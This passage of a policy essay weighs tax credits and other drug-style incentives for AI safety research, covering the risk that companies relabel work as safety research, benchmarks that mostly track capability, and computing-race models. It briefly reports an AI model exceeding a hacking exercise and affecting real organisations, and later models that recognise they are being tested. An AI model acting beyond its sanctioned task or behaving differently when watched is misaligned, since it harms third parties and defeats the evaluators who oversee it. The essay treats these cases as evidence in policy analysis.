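Arbel defends subsidizing some of the world's richest companies by arguing that a credit can change which projects they choose, as he thinks the orphan credit did for drug companies. The credit can be tiny compared with a company's budget, as long as it is larger than the difference in value to the company between the project it would otherwise choose and the one it would pass over.

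Arbel's main example is OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on severe risks from AI. Arbel writes that the team got only 1% to 2%. OpenAI disbanded it less than a year after the promise, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote on resigning that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had the chips but used them for other things. Because safety budgets are small, a modest credit can matter to the people who manage them. Matrix's $10 million credit is 1% of its income but a quarter of its safety spending.

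The early rise in rare-disease trials gives this argument some support. Bedaquiline's supporters at Janssen also reportedly used the prospect of a voucher to defend the project. Arbel hopes a credit would help in a similar way in AI, where every American lab has people who push for safety and could use it to strengthen their case. He also cites the hundreds of orphan drugs approved since 1983, but that is weaker evidence because the Act was only one of several causes of those approvals.

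However, a 25% credit can close a gap in returns between safety and commercial research of at most 25 cents per dollar spent. Suppose a dollar of commercial research returns $1.10 to the company, while a dollar spent on making chatbots harder to trick returns 90 cents. The credit raises the 90 cents to $1.15, so the company chooses the safety project. Research on a rare catastrophe might return 10 cents, since few customers would pay for it. With the credit it returns 35 cents, and the company still chooses the commercial project.

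The credit would therefore mostly attract research that already has some commercial value. The orphan credit likewise did little for the rarest diseases.

The tax saving also has to reach the people who allocate staff and chips. The company's finance department receives it, so a research director has no reason to consider it when deciding where to put the next team unless the company adds it to the safety team's budget. Arbel imagines a director who does weigh the credit in that decision.

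### Relabeling costs less than diverting money

Arbel thinks the most serious objection to his plan is that safety research is hard to distinguish from general work on AI capabilities. He replies that companies already have all the incentive they need to make their models more powerful. He argues that it would be economically irrational for them to design an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy to that work, especially given the damage to their reputations if the scheme were discovered.

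This is convincing as an argument about diversion, because a developer that already spends billions of dollars on capabilities would gain very little from secretly adding $10 million to that spending.

But a company can relabel its work without diverting anything. Its researchers carry on as before, while its tax department describes more of what they do as safety research. The company gains the credit and takes on only some paperwork and the risk of an audit. Drug companies didn't need an elaborate scheme to relabel their trials either, and Yin tentatively estimated that relabeling accounted for 10% or more of the trials the Orphan Drug Act generated.

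ARI's baseline could make relabeling very profitable. Suppose Matrix does $39 million of safety research, the same as last year, and relabels $1 million of existing product testing as safety research, so that it reports $40 million. If the credit covers all qualifying spending, Matrix collects $10 million without doing any new research. Even if Matrix would lose the whole credit and pay a 20% penalty if caught, relabeling is profitable on average unless auditors catch more than 83% of such claims. If the credit covers only the increase, the same relabeling earns $250,000.

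Reputation is a weak safeguard against relabeling because much of the relabeled work would be respectable. Few people would be shocked if a company counted privacy engineering or routine model testing as safety research, especially if the law listed those fields.

ARI's publication rule would help more. The government does not disclose who claims the orphan credit, whereas under ARI's plan outsiders could read the findings and object to weak ones. A company would also hesitate to relabel a valuable method as safety research if doing so meant revealing the method to competitors, though it would readily publish a routine test report.

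### What audits could check

Arbel writes that he and Eyal-Cohen designed attestation and audit mechanisms to address this problem. His website's summary of *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel 2025) describes three safeguards in the draft: the IRS would draw on its experience with research credits, companies would have to keep detailed safety documentation, and officials would use industry benchmarks as they emerged. Narotzki adds that the draft would start with broad but verifiable categories of spending and refine them as the field matured.

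These measures would catch a company that invented expenses or could not show what its researchers had done. They would be less useful against a company that relabeled capabilities research as safety research. The IRS has experience judging whether work counts as research, but the general credit does not require it to distinguish safety work from capabilities work, and the company writes the documentation itself. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, even when developers have not worked on safety specifically.

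For orphan drugs, the FDA decides whether a drug qualifies before the IRS looks at a company's spending. ARI would let the tax authorities consult technical agencies, but none of those agencies would have to approve a project before a company claimed the credit. Narotzki reports that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel recognize the gap in tax officials' expertise, and that the officials might need extensive retraining or help from outside experts.

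## Why AI safety research is harder to define and verify than drug research

Hiring outside experts would help tax officials only if the experts had something definite to check. For an orphan drug, officials can rely on a few plain facts without judging the science, but AI safety research has only weak substitutes for those facts.

| What the authority needs to know | Rare-disease drug | Nearest equivalent in AI safety |
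|---|---|---|
| What problem the work addresses | A named disease | A topic, such as one of ARI's eight research areas |
| Whether the work qualifies | A patient count | The company's account of its purpose |
| Whether the work took place | A trial in a public registry | Internal project and computing records |
| Whether it succeeded | An FDA decision | Benchmark scores or an assessor's opinion |

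The drug criteria are flawed too, because companies got under the patient limit by dividing common diseases into narrower ones, and approval doesn't show that a drug needed a subsidy. But outsiders could see the patient counts, trials and approvals. In AI safety, the company holds most of the facts, and experts disagree about how to interpret them.

### Training from human feedback

Much safety work also makes products better, and training from human feedback is the clearest example. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot until it produces answers that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop this method, and companies use it to teach chatbots both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow instructions and write clearly, which customers pay for.

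Suppose a developer spends $40 million training a chatbot on raters' comparisons of its answers, and a fifth of the comparisons involve dangerous requests. A 25% credit for safety research would pay $10 million if all the training qualified and $2 million if only that fifth did. The developer's invoices wouldn't show how much was spent on safety, because the same raters and training run also make the chatbot more useful. Even a single comparison can be hard to classify, since a rater who prefers a correct answer about medicine doses to a wrong one makes the chatbot both safer and more useful.

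People also tend to prefer more intelligent assistants, so training a model to please them may largely mean making it more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether benchmarks for alignment with human preferences and for other kinds of safety measured anything distinct from capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

### How the 2024 study separated safety from capability

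Ren and colleagues first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 general tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the test results on a common scale and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. Each model's capability score was its value on this component, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

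Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to score as less safe. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
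|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
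| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with model capability. On MT-Bench, some of the best models without chat training beat many models that had it. A developer could therefore raise its score on such benchmarks by training a larger model, and a subsidy tied to that score would pay for the larger model.

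The choice of metric also matters. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, was strongly correlated with accuracy (95.5%), while another, calibration error, was only weakly correlated with it (20.1%).

These correlations compare different models, so they can't show whether a particular safety project worked. To check that, an auditor could test one model before and after the project and see whether safety improved more than capability. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have adopted such controls before and then drifted away from them. They also observe that researchers applying for grants have reason to present capability work as safety work. A tax credit would give companies the same reason.

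### Newer benchmarks often disagree

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability than to scores on other benchmarks for the same concept. Two benchmarks for bias, or two for refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models in unrelated orders.

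In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias test, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may reason badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

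Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several separate properties. Either way, legislators would have trouble writing a definition, because they have to specify what the law pays for.

Tests of AI agents, which act with software tools instead of only answering questions, have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four of them. One, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and pick out the unsafe ones. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

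2π / (1 + π).

With 52.7% of records unsafe, that comes to 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models tested. Arbel suggests a public safety leaderboard, partly because he thinks companies could not easily fake the prestige of topping it. This result shows that the scoring rule would have to be designed very carefully.

Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of 18 models, although on R-Judge it labeled only 4% of the harmless records as safe. AgentHarm's score does not separately credit refusals, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

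Newer research also shows that some safety research achieves things that capability research does not, and that tests can sometimes detect the difference, which helps the case for a subsidy. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general progress would predict. By contrast, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that safety instructions in an agent's prompt usually cut unsafe behavior by only 5–10%.

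### No test certifies that a model is safe

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use in stated patients. Because acoziborole cures sleeping sickness most of the time, a trial with 208 patients could show that it works. A safety test for a general-purpose model has to show that something rare does not happen, across uses that nobody has listed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that the same ability can help a chemistry student or someone who wants to cause harm, so whether a model is safe depends partly on who uses it.

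If a model fails on a fraction *q* of tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *q* is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, and about 3 million for one in a million. Drug trials have the same problem with rare side effects, which are often found only after approval. But the calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

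Neither assumption is safe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The model had internet access, and AISI ran it without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the nine runs can't be used to estimate how often a released model would do this. Most agent-safety benchmarks (34 of the 40 in the *Taxonomy* survey) avoid such incidents by isolating the agent, but isolation makes the tests less like real use.

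Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed the scenario, but they more often remarked that they were being tested (AISI, October 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). The lower attack rate could mean that the models were safer or that they were better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists test awareness among the limits of its assessment. Drug trials do not have this problem, since a parasite cannot recognize a trial and change its behavior.

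With no pass mark to meet, Anthropic argues in its Risk Report that the risk from its models is low. The section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, rests on eight claims, including that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

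A finding of "low risk" like METR's would be a poor basis for a reward. METR was not assessing a subsidy, but paying Anthropic for that finding would have rewarded it largely for what its models could not yet do. The finding could also become false with the next model, whereas an approved drug remains the same molecule.

The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a second review, on the risk that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So even when a company has written down a threshold in advance, people can dispute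 whether its models have crossed it.

### What developers spend now

To tell how much research a subsidy adds, the government has to know what companies would have spent without it. The natural starting point is current spending, which outsiders know only roughly. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that tens to hundreds of dollars go to capability for each dollar that goes to safety. At those ratios, a developer with a $10 billion capability budget might spend $500 million on safety (a ratio of 20) or $50 million (a ratio of 200). If that developer reported $200 million of safety research after a credit began, the government couldn't tell whether it had quadrupled its spending or cut it by more than half.

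US accounting rules require public companies to report their total research spending but not how much of it goes to safety. Computing power is a large part of the cost, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training as examples of information that may be too commercially sensitive to publish.

Public promises are also an unreliable guide to the baseline. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of its computing power, which by Arbel's figures was 10 to 20 times what the team got. If officials had used that promise as the baseline, the team's computing power could have grown fivefold without earning any credit.

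Researchers would also struggle to measure a credit's effect afterwards. Yin could study the Orphan Drug Act because industry publications listed new trials for both qualifying and non-qualifying diseases. No comparable record covers AI safety projects, including the ones that companies abandon. Counting papers would not solve this, because a company that has to publish to get the credit may release work it would have done anyway but kept private. Other developers would benefit from reading that work, but the increase in papers would not show that companies had done more research.

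Spending may become a worse measure as AI does more of the research. If a safety team can run twice as many experiments as last year for the same money, its spending will not reflect the growth in its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant AI abilities are also getting harder to measure.

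### What outsiders can check

Officials may not need to judge whether a whole model is safe, since outsiders can check specific results by trying out a published tool, repeating an experiment, or rerunning an attack after a developer has fixed the weakness it exploited. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that tests can measure a narrow property well. Across 19 models, those that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreak prompts, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. The uncertainty range is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the result does not extend to safety in general.

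Testing a model on both harmful and harmless requests can also catch a crude fix. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. An auditor who ran both tests would notice if a developer had simply made its model refuse more of everything. But payment for a verified fix may still be a windfall, because developers already have commercial reasons to repair weaknesses that embarrass them.

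Drug regulators also often accept indirect evidence. The FDA approved Praluent, the cholesterol drug whose review Sanofi sped up with a voucher, because it lowered cholesterol. No large trial had yet shown that it prevented heart attacks. Indirect measures like cholesterol, called surrogate endpoints, can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a large trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

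Medical researchers could correct that mistake because they could count the deaths. AI developers can do something similar for common failures, such as chatbots that give dangerous advice. But if a catastrophe has never happened, they have no outcomes to check a benchmark against. The comparison with surrogate endpoints therefore supports paying for work on frequent, visible failures more than for work on the extreme risks that companies have the least reason to study.

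According to Narotzki, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel reply that waiting for perfect measures would favor capability research. Arbel also expects subsidized research to improve the benchmarks. That is a good reason to fund research on measurement, but a tax official would still need a way to decide which of today's projects qualify.

Outside assessors are getting better access to AI companies. In a pilot that began in February 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the team's reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded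 assessments*, 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

The government has also set deadlines under a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

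These arrangements concern the risks models pose and the controls companies have in place, and none appears to cover research spending. Assessors with an employee's access could probably compare a company's reported safety budget with the staff and chips its safety teams get, which the IRS could hardly do alone. They would still need a rule for how much of the human feedback training to count, and they could only estimate what the company would have spent without the credit.

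## Which drug incentives could be adapted for AI safety

Even with a clear rule for what counts as safety research, a tax credit helps only companies that owe tax. Other drug incentives depend on an official review that companies want to speed up, or on a buyer that keeps its promises.

| Incentive | What it needs | What AI offers |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Taxable profit or a cash refund | Profits that come and go |
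| Review voucher | A slow official review | An informal US review lasting days or weeks |
| Longer exclusivity | Protection from copying that would otherwise run out | Models that newer models soon replace |
| Reward or mandate for testing | A product in use and a way to test it | Many models in use, imperfect tests |
| Delinked payment | A buyer, a specification and a lasting promise | Possible buyers, no agreed specification |
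| Nonprofit partnership | Independent researchers with computing power and access to models | Many researchers, much less of the other two |

### Credits for companies that lose money

Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) blames the loss on short-term contracts for computing power.

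These figures don't show whether Anthropic will owe tax for 2026, because tax rules differ from accounting rules and companies pay tax on a whole year's income. But they show that a developer can move from profit to loss within three months by buying more chips. An ordinary credit would then be worth least to the companies spending most heavily on the AI race. A $25 million credit that a developer could not use for three years would be worth about $19 million at a 10% cost of capital.

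The cash refund that Haykel suggests would solve this problem. In a Belfer Center brief, Taylor suggests letting startups use unused credits as collateral for loans and pass them on to a buyer. Taylor would perhaps limit this to companies with fewer than 50 employees, which would exclude the leading AI developers.

Some of the money would go into higher salaries. Taylor cites a Dutch research incentive that had a "wage effect of 25%" because companies used it to compete for top scientists and spent less on the research itself. Experienced AI safety researchers are also scarce, so a credit might at first raise their pay more than their number. Higher pay could draw more people into the field later.

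### When cheaper computing makes a race more dangerous

A company could also spend the money it saves on more powerful models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a related problem in which developers race to build an advanced AI system, and each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, but nobody collects the prize if a disaster happens.

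Let *x* be the computing power a developer puts into performance and *y* the amount it puts into safety. Performance *P* and safety *S* are

*P* = *Bx*^β and *S* = *Ay*^α*P*^(−θ).

*S* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *S* = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer's research is, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more computing power. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves.

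If a developer doubles both *x* and *y*, *S* is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 16% if θ is 1.5. Cheaper computing therefore makes a race between identical developers safer only if θ is less than α/β, and nobody knows the real value of θ.

Subsidizing just one developer can also increase or reduce safety. A very large subsidy makes the race safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. A modest one may lead rivals to skimp on safety to keep up. Even a subsidy for the more safety-conscious developer often reduces safety, unless its rival thinks safety is trivially easy. In some of the cases the paper examines, the best policy is no subsidy.

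Unlike these subsidies, a research credit lowers the price of safety work alone. Jensen and colleagues don't study that case, but the table extends their equations to it. It assumes two identical developers, either of which can cause a disaster, and sets α and β to 0.5. Each developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster before the subsidy, and they lose only the prize if a disaster happens.

| θ | 25% off all computing | 25% off safety computing only |
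|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| 1.5 | 89.6% | 90.7% |

The credit for safety computing helps in all three rows. At θ = 1, each developer buys about 25% more computing power for safety and 4% more for performance. Developers buy more for performance because winning the prize is worth more when it is less likely to end in disaster.

The percentages depend on invented inputs, but the difference between the columns matters for policy. If companies can relabel performance work as safety research, a credit meant to have the effects in the right-hand column starts to have those in the left-hand column. The credit might then make the race more dangerous, whereas relabeling an orphan drug trial mostly wasted public money.

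In this simple model, developers choose once, cannot enter or leave the race, and buy only computing power. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims at many combinations of inputs but did not prove them. In his summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen writes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

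### What safety research displaces

The model also assumes that developers can buy as much computing power as they want. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes a fixed supply. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", for which demand has historically exceeded capacity. If supply is fixed, extra computing power for safety must be taken from serving customers or from research on more powerful models.

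Taking computing power for safety research from customers doesn't change when new models are released. Taking it from capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait for better models. Gan compares the two sources by how much risk each reduces per unit of service customers lose. In his baseline, capability research is the better source if it uses more than about 64% of the computing power left after a small share is set aside for safety. In one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers.

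A tax credit would leave this choice to the company, which has reason to put its profits ahead of the risk to the public. The fixed supply of chips also weakens Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's argument that a credit need not slow American developers, because when chips are scarce, more safety research has to slow other work.

### A voucher for faster release

A priority review voucher has value only if products must wait for review. US law does not require a license to release an AI model, so a voucher would have no licensing review to speed up. President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement to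 create mandatory licensing.

It soon looked less voluntary. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved partners at the government's request, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI got clearance for a broad launch around July 8.

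The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to a CNBC report reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). China restricts releases more explicitly. Its government can block AI products from reaching the public and control their output, according to the James Madison Institute, a US think tank.

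Even a short delay in releasing a model can be expensive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $185 million a day. If a new model raised that by a tenth, releasing it 12 days earlier would bring in about $220 million before costs, roughly what a drug voucher sells for. But to estimate that value, a company would need to know how long the review normally takes and which models it covers. The administration finalized its framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that it was still secret.

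The larger objection is that rewarding safety research by shortening the 30 days would weaken a safety check, most likely on the newest and most capable models. A drug voucher gives FDA reviewers less time to read trial results, but the drug maker has finished the trials before the review begins. In the US arrangement for AI, the government does its own testing during the 30 days.

Arbel's proposed "AI Safety Charter" would give developers with a strong safety record faster security clearances for their staff and priority in government purchasing. Neither benefit has to shorten the testing of a model. The charter would also streamline regulatory compliance, which would be harmless as long as it reduced paperwork rather than testing.

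### Exclusivity and the spread of safety methods

Exclusivity would keep other developers from using a safety method, but the public wants them all to use it as soon as possible. Arbel's example is Volvo, which in 1959 let its competitors use the three-point seat belt. By Volvo's count, seat belts have since saved more than a million lives.

He proposes a compromise in which the inventor of a safety method would patent it but have to license it to any competitor on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" terms, at a modest royalty. If companies with combined sales of $50 billion a year used a method and paid 0.1% of those sales, its inventor would collect $50 million a year. The method would also become public, because a patent application describes the invention.

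Royalties on AI safety methods would be harder to collect than royalties on drugs. Anyone can buy a pill and analyze it, but a developer can use a training method inside its own data centers without outsiders noticing. It might also change the method just enough to avoid the patent. Even a small royalty would make developers pay to become safer, though a government could remove that obstacle by paying the royalty itself.

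Longer legal protection for another product, the reward offered by the pediatric extension and Europe's antibiotic voucher, looks even less suitable for AI safety work. It is valuable to drug companies because a best-selling drug loses most of its sales to generics on a fairly predictable date. An AI model loses customers when a better model appears, and no extension of legal protection can prevent that. This is an inference from how the drug rewards work, and Arbel does not propose such an extension.

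### Paying for tests or requiring them

The pediatric programs are a closer parallel because they produced evidence about products people were already using. Governments could similarly pay or require developers to test released models.

California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on advanced AI that center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws' effects still depend largely on how the states carry them out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's choices as important for AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

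Tsoy finds that, for everyday errors, a minimum safety level leads companies to invest more in safety. A strict minimum, however, lowers their profits and could slow adoption or drive a developer out of the market. In an earlier model he discusses, weak rules could reduce safety investment, but his own model does not show this effect. Jensen and colleagues cite research by The Anh Han and others in which penalties for unsafe development and rewards for safe development both reduce risk under certain conditions, though penalties, unlike rewards, can hold back innovation too much.

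The drug record suggests requiring the largest developers to evaluate their models rather than rewarding them for it. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $5 million. A company with billions in revenue can afford that, and a reward that grew with sales would overpay it, as the pediatric extension overpaid the makers of best-selling drugs. The requirement would need firm deadlines and real penalties. Drug companies finished only 55% of the required pediatric studies that were due by the end of 2024, and an AI model may be obsolete before a late evaluation is finished.

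Public money makes more sense for models that no company has a reason to test. Neither the pediatric reward nor the mandate prompted many studies of old drugs without patents. The nearest AI equivalent is a model that anyone can download, whose developer may earn nothing from it or be in another country. A government could pay independent evaluators a fixed fee for each completed test, whatever the result. The evaluators would publish their findings, so a developer could not hide bad results. No AI program has tried this combination of requirements and fees.

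### A buyer for safety methods

Under a delinked payment, a government would pay the inventor of a safety method a fixed amount each year and let every developer use the method for free. Unlike a royalty, this would encourage developers to adopt it. Annual payments would also give the inventor a reason to keep updating the method as models change.

The reward for an AI safety project could be much smaller than for an antibiotic. In the earlier example, an antibiotic project ten years from approval with a 5% chance of success needed $52 of reward for each dollar of shortfall. A safety project that takes two years and has a 25% chance of success needs less than $5, at the same 10% cost of capital. Covering a $10 million shortfall would therefore require a reward of about $48 million. The $1 million minimum prize in the AI Grand Challenges Act would cover a shortfall of only about $200,000 for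 such a project.

But the buyer has to specify what it will pay for, and it is hard to write a test for AI safety that stays meaningful. A narrow target, such as a tool that detects one known kind of attack, would be easier to judge than "alignment", but it would leave out the less predictable research that might matter most.

The promise also has to last. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend, would open a second round. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* promised it for that summer. *The Alignment Project*, also from the institute, now says a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who apply for a grant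 lose little if a round is canceled, but a company that had spent two years working toward a promised reward would lose much more if the reward were withdrawn.

### Funding independent researchers

The Alignment Project's first round is the best current evidence on whether independent researchers are available. The UK AI Security Institute launched the project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and new partners raised the total to £27 million. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

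One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. Economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. A Stanford team is trying to make the outcome of training more predictable.

Far more researchers want grants than receive them, although some rejected proposals may have been weak. It is too early to judge the research. The £27 million total is less than Anthropic takes in on an average day.

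The Alignment Project resembles CARB-X, the antibiotic grant program, more than DNDi, because researchers propose the projects and run them, though the institute's staff help applicants improve their plans and can advise them later. A partnership modeled on DNDi would first write a profile of the method it wanted, including what the method should detect and how much it would be allowed to slow a model down. The partnership would then hire universities and companies to build the method, and drop the weakest attempts.

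Such a partnership would need AI companies to provide computing power and access to their most advanced models. The Alignment Project planned to offer up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT. Drug companies give up little when they license a compound to DNDi, whereas an AI company's best models are its most valuable property. Anthropic and OpenAI now give some access to outside assessors, which suggests that agreements are possible, but those assessors evaluate risk and do not run a research program.

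Another concern is that researchers who rely on AI companies for money, chips and models may hesitate to publish results that embarrass those companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, 21% of the total. That is within the 25% limit that DNDi sets for any one donor, but Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also fund the project.

Two other sources of money would depend less on goodwill. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that requiring developers to buy insurance from a mutual insurer, which its customers own, would in effect make them fund joint safety research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the question of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. In Jensen and colleagues' model, more expensive computing makes a race safer when θ is high, so a chip tax might reduce risk even before anyone spent the revenue. If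 θ is low, the tax itself would increase risk, and the research would have to offset that increase before it could reduce risk overall.

### Programs that take years, models that change in months

Drug incentives work slowly. Rare-disease trials rose within a few years of the Orphan Drug Act, but approvals took much longer, and studies of the tropical disease voucher were still inconclusive more than a decade after it began.

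AI policy has had much less time. About two months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 and the export controls in June. Gan uses a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which, at full speed, 18 months pass between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. A tax refund could take most of that time to reach a company.

In his model, safety research does the most good early, because whatever researchers learn reduces all the later risk. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it would be 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it would be 25%. These starting risks are assumptions, not estimates, and the result depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk.

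Researchers can start soonest with grants and direct contracts, which pay before the work is done. The Alignment Project announced its first awards seven months after its launch, and researchers could start at once. For a new tax credit, Congress would have to pass a law, and the Treasury would have to write rules before companies knew what qualified.

If a safety project takes only a year or two, officials could learn whether an incentive works in time to change it, which was rarely possible with drugs. Arbel would update the requirements for his safety certificates once or twice a year. A research credit might need similar updates, but frequent changes would make it less valuable to companies, which plan around rules they expect to last.
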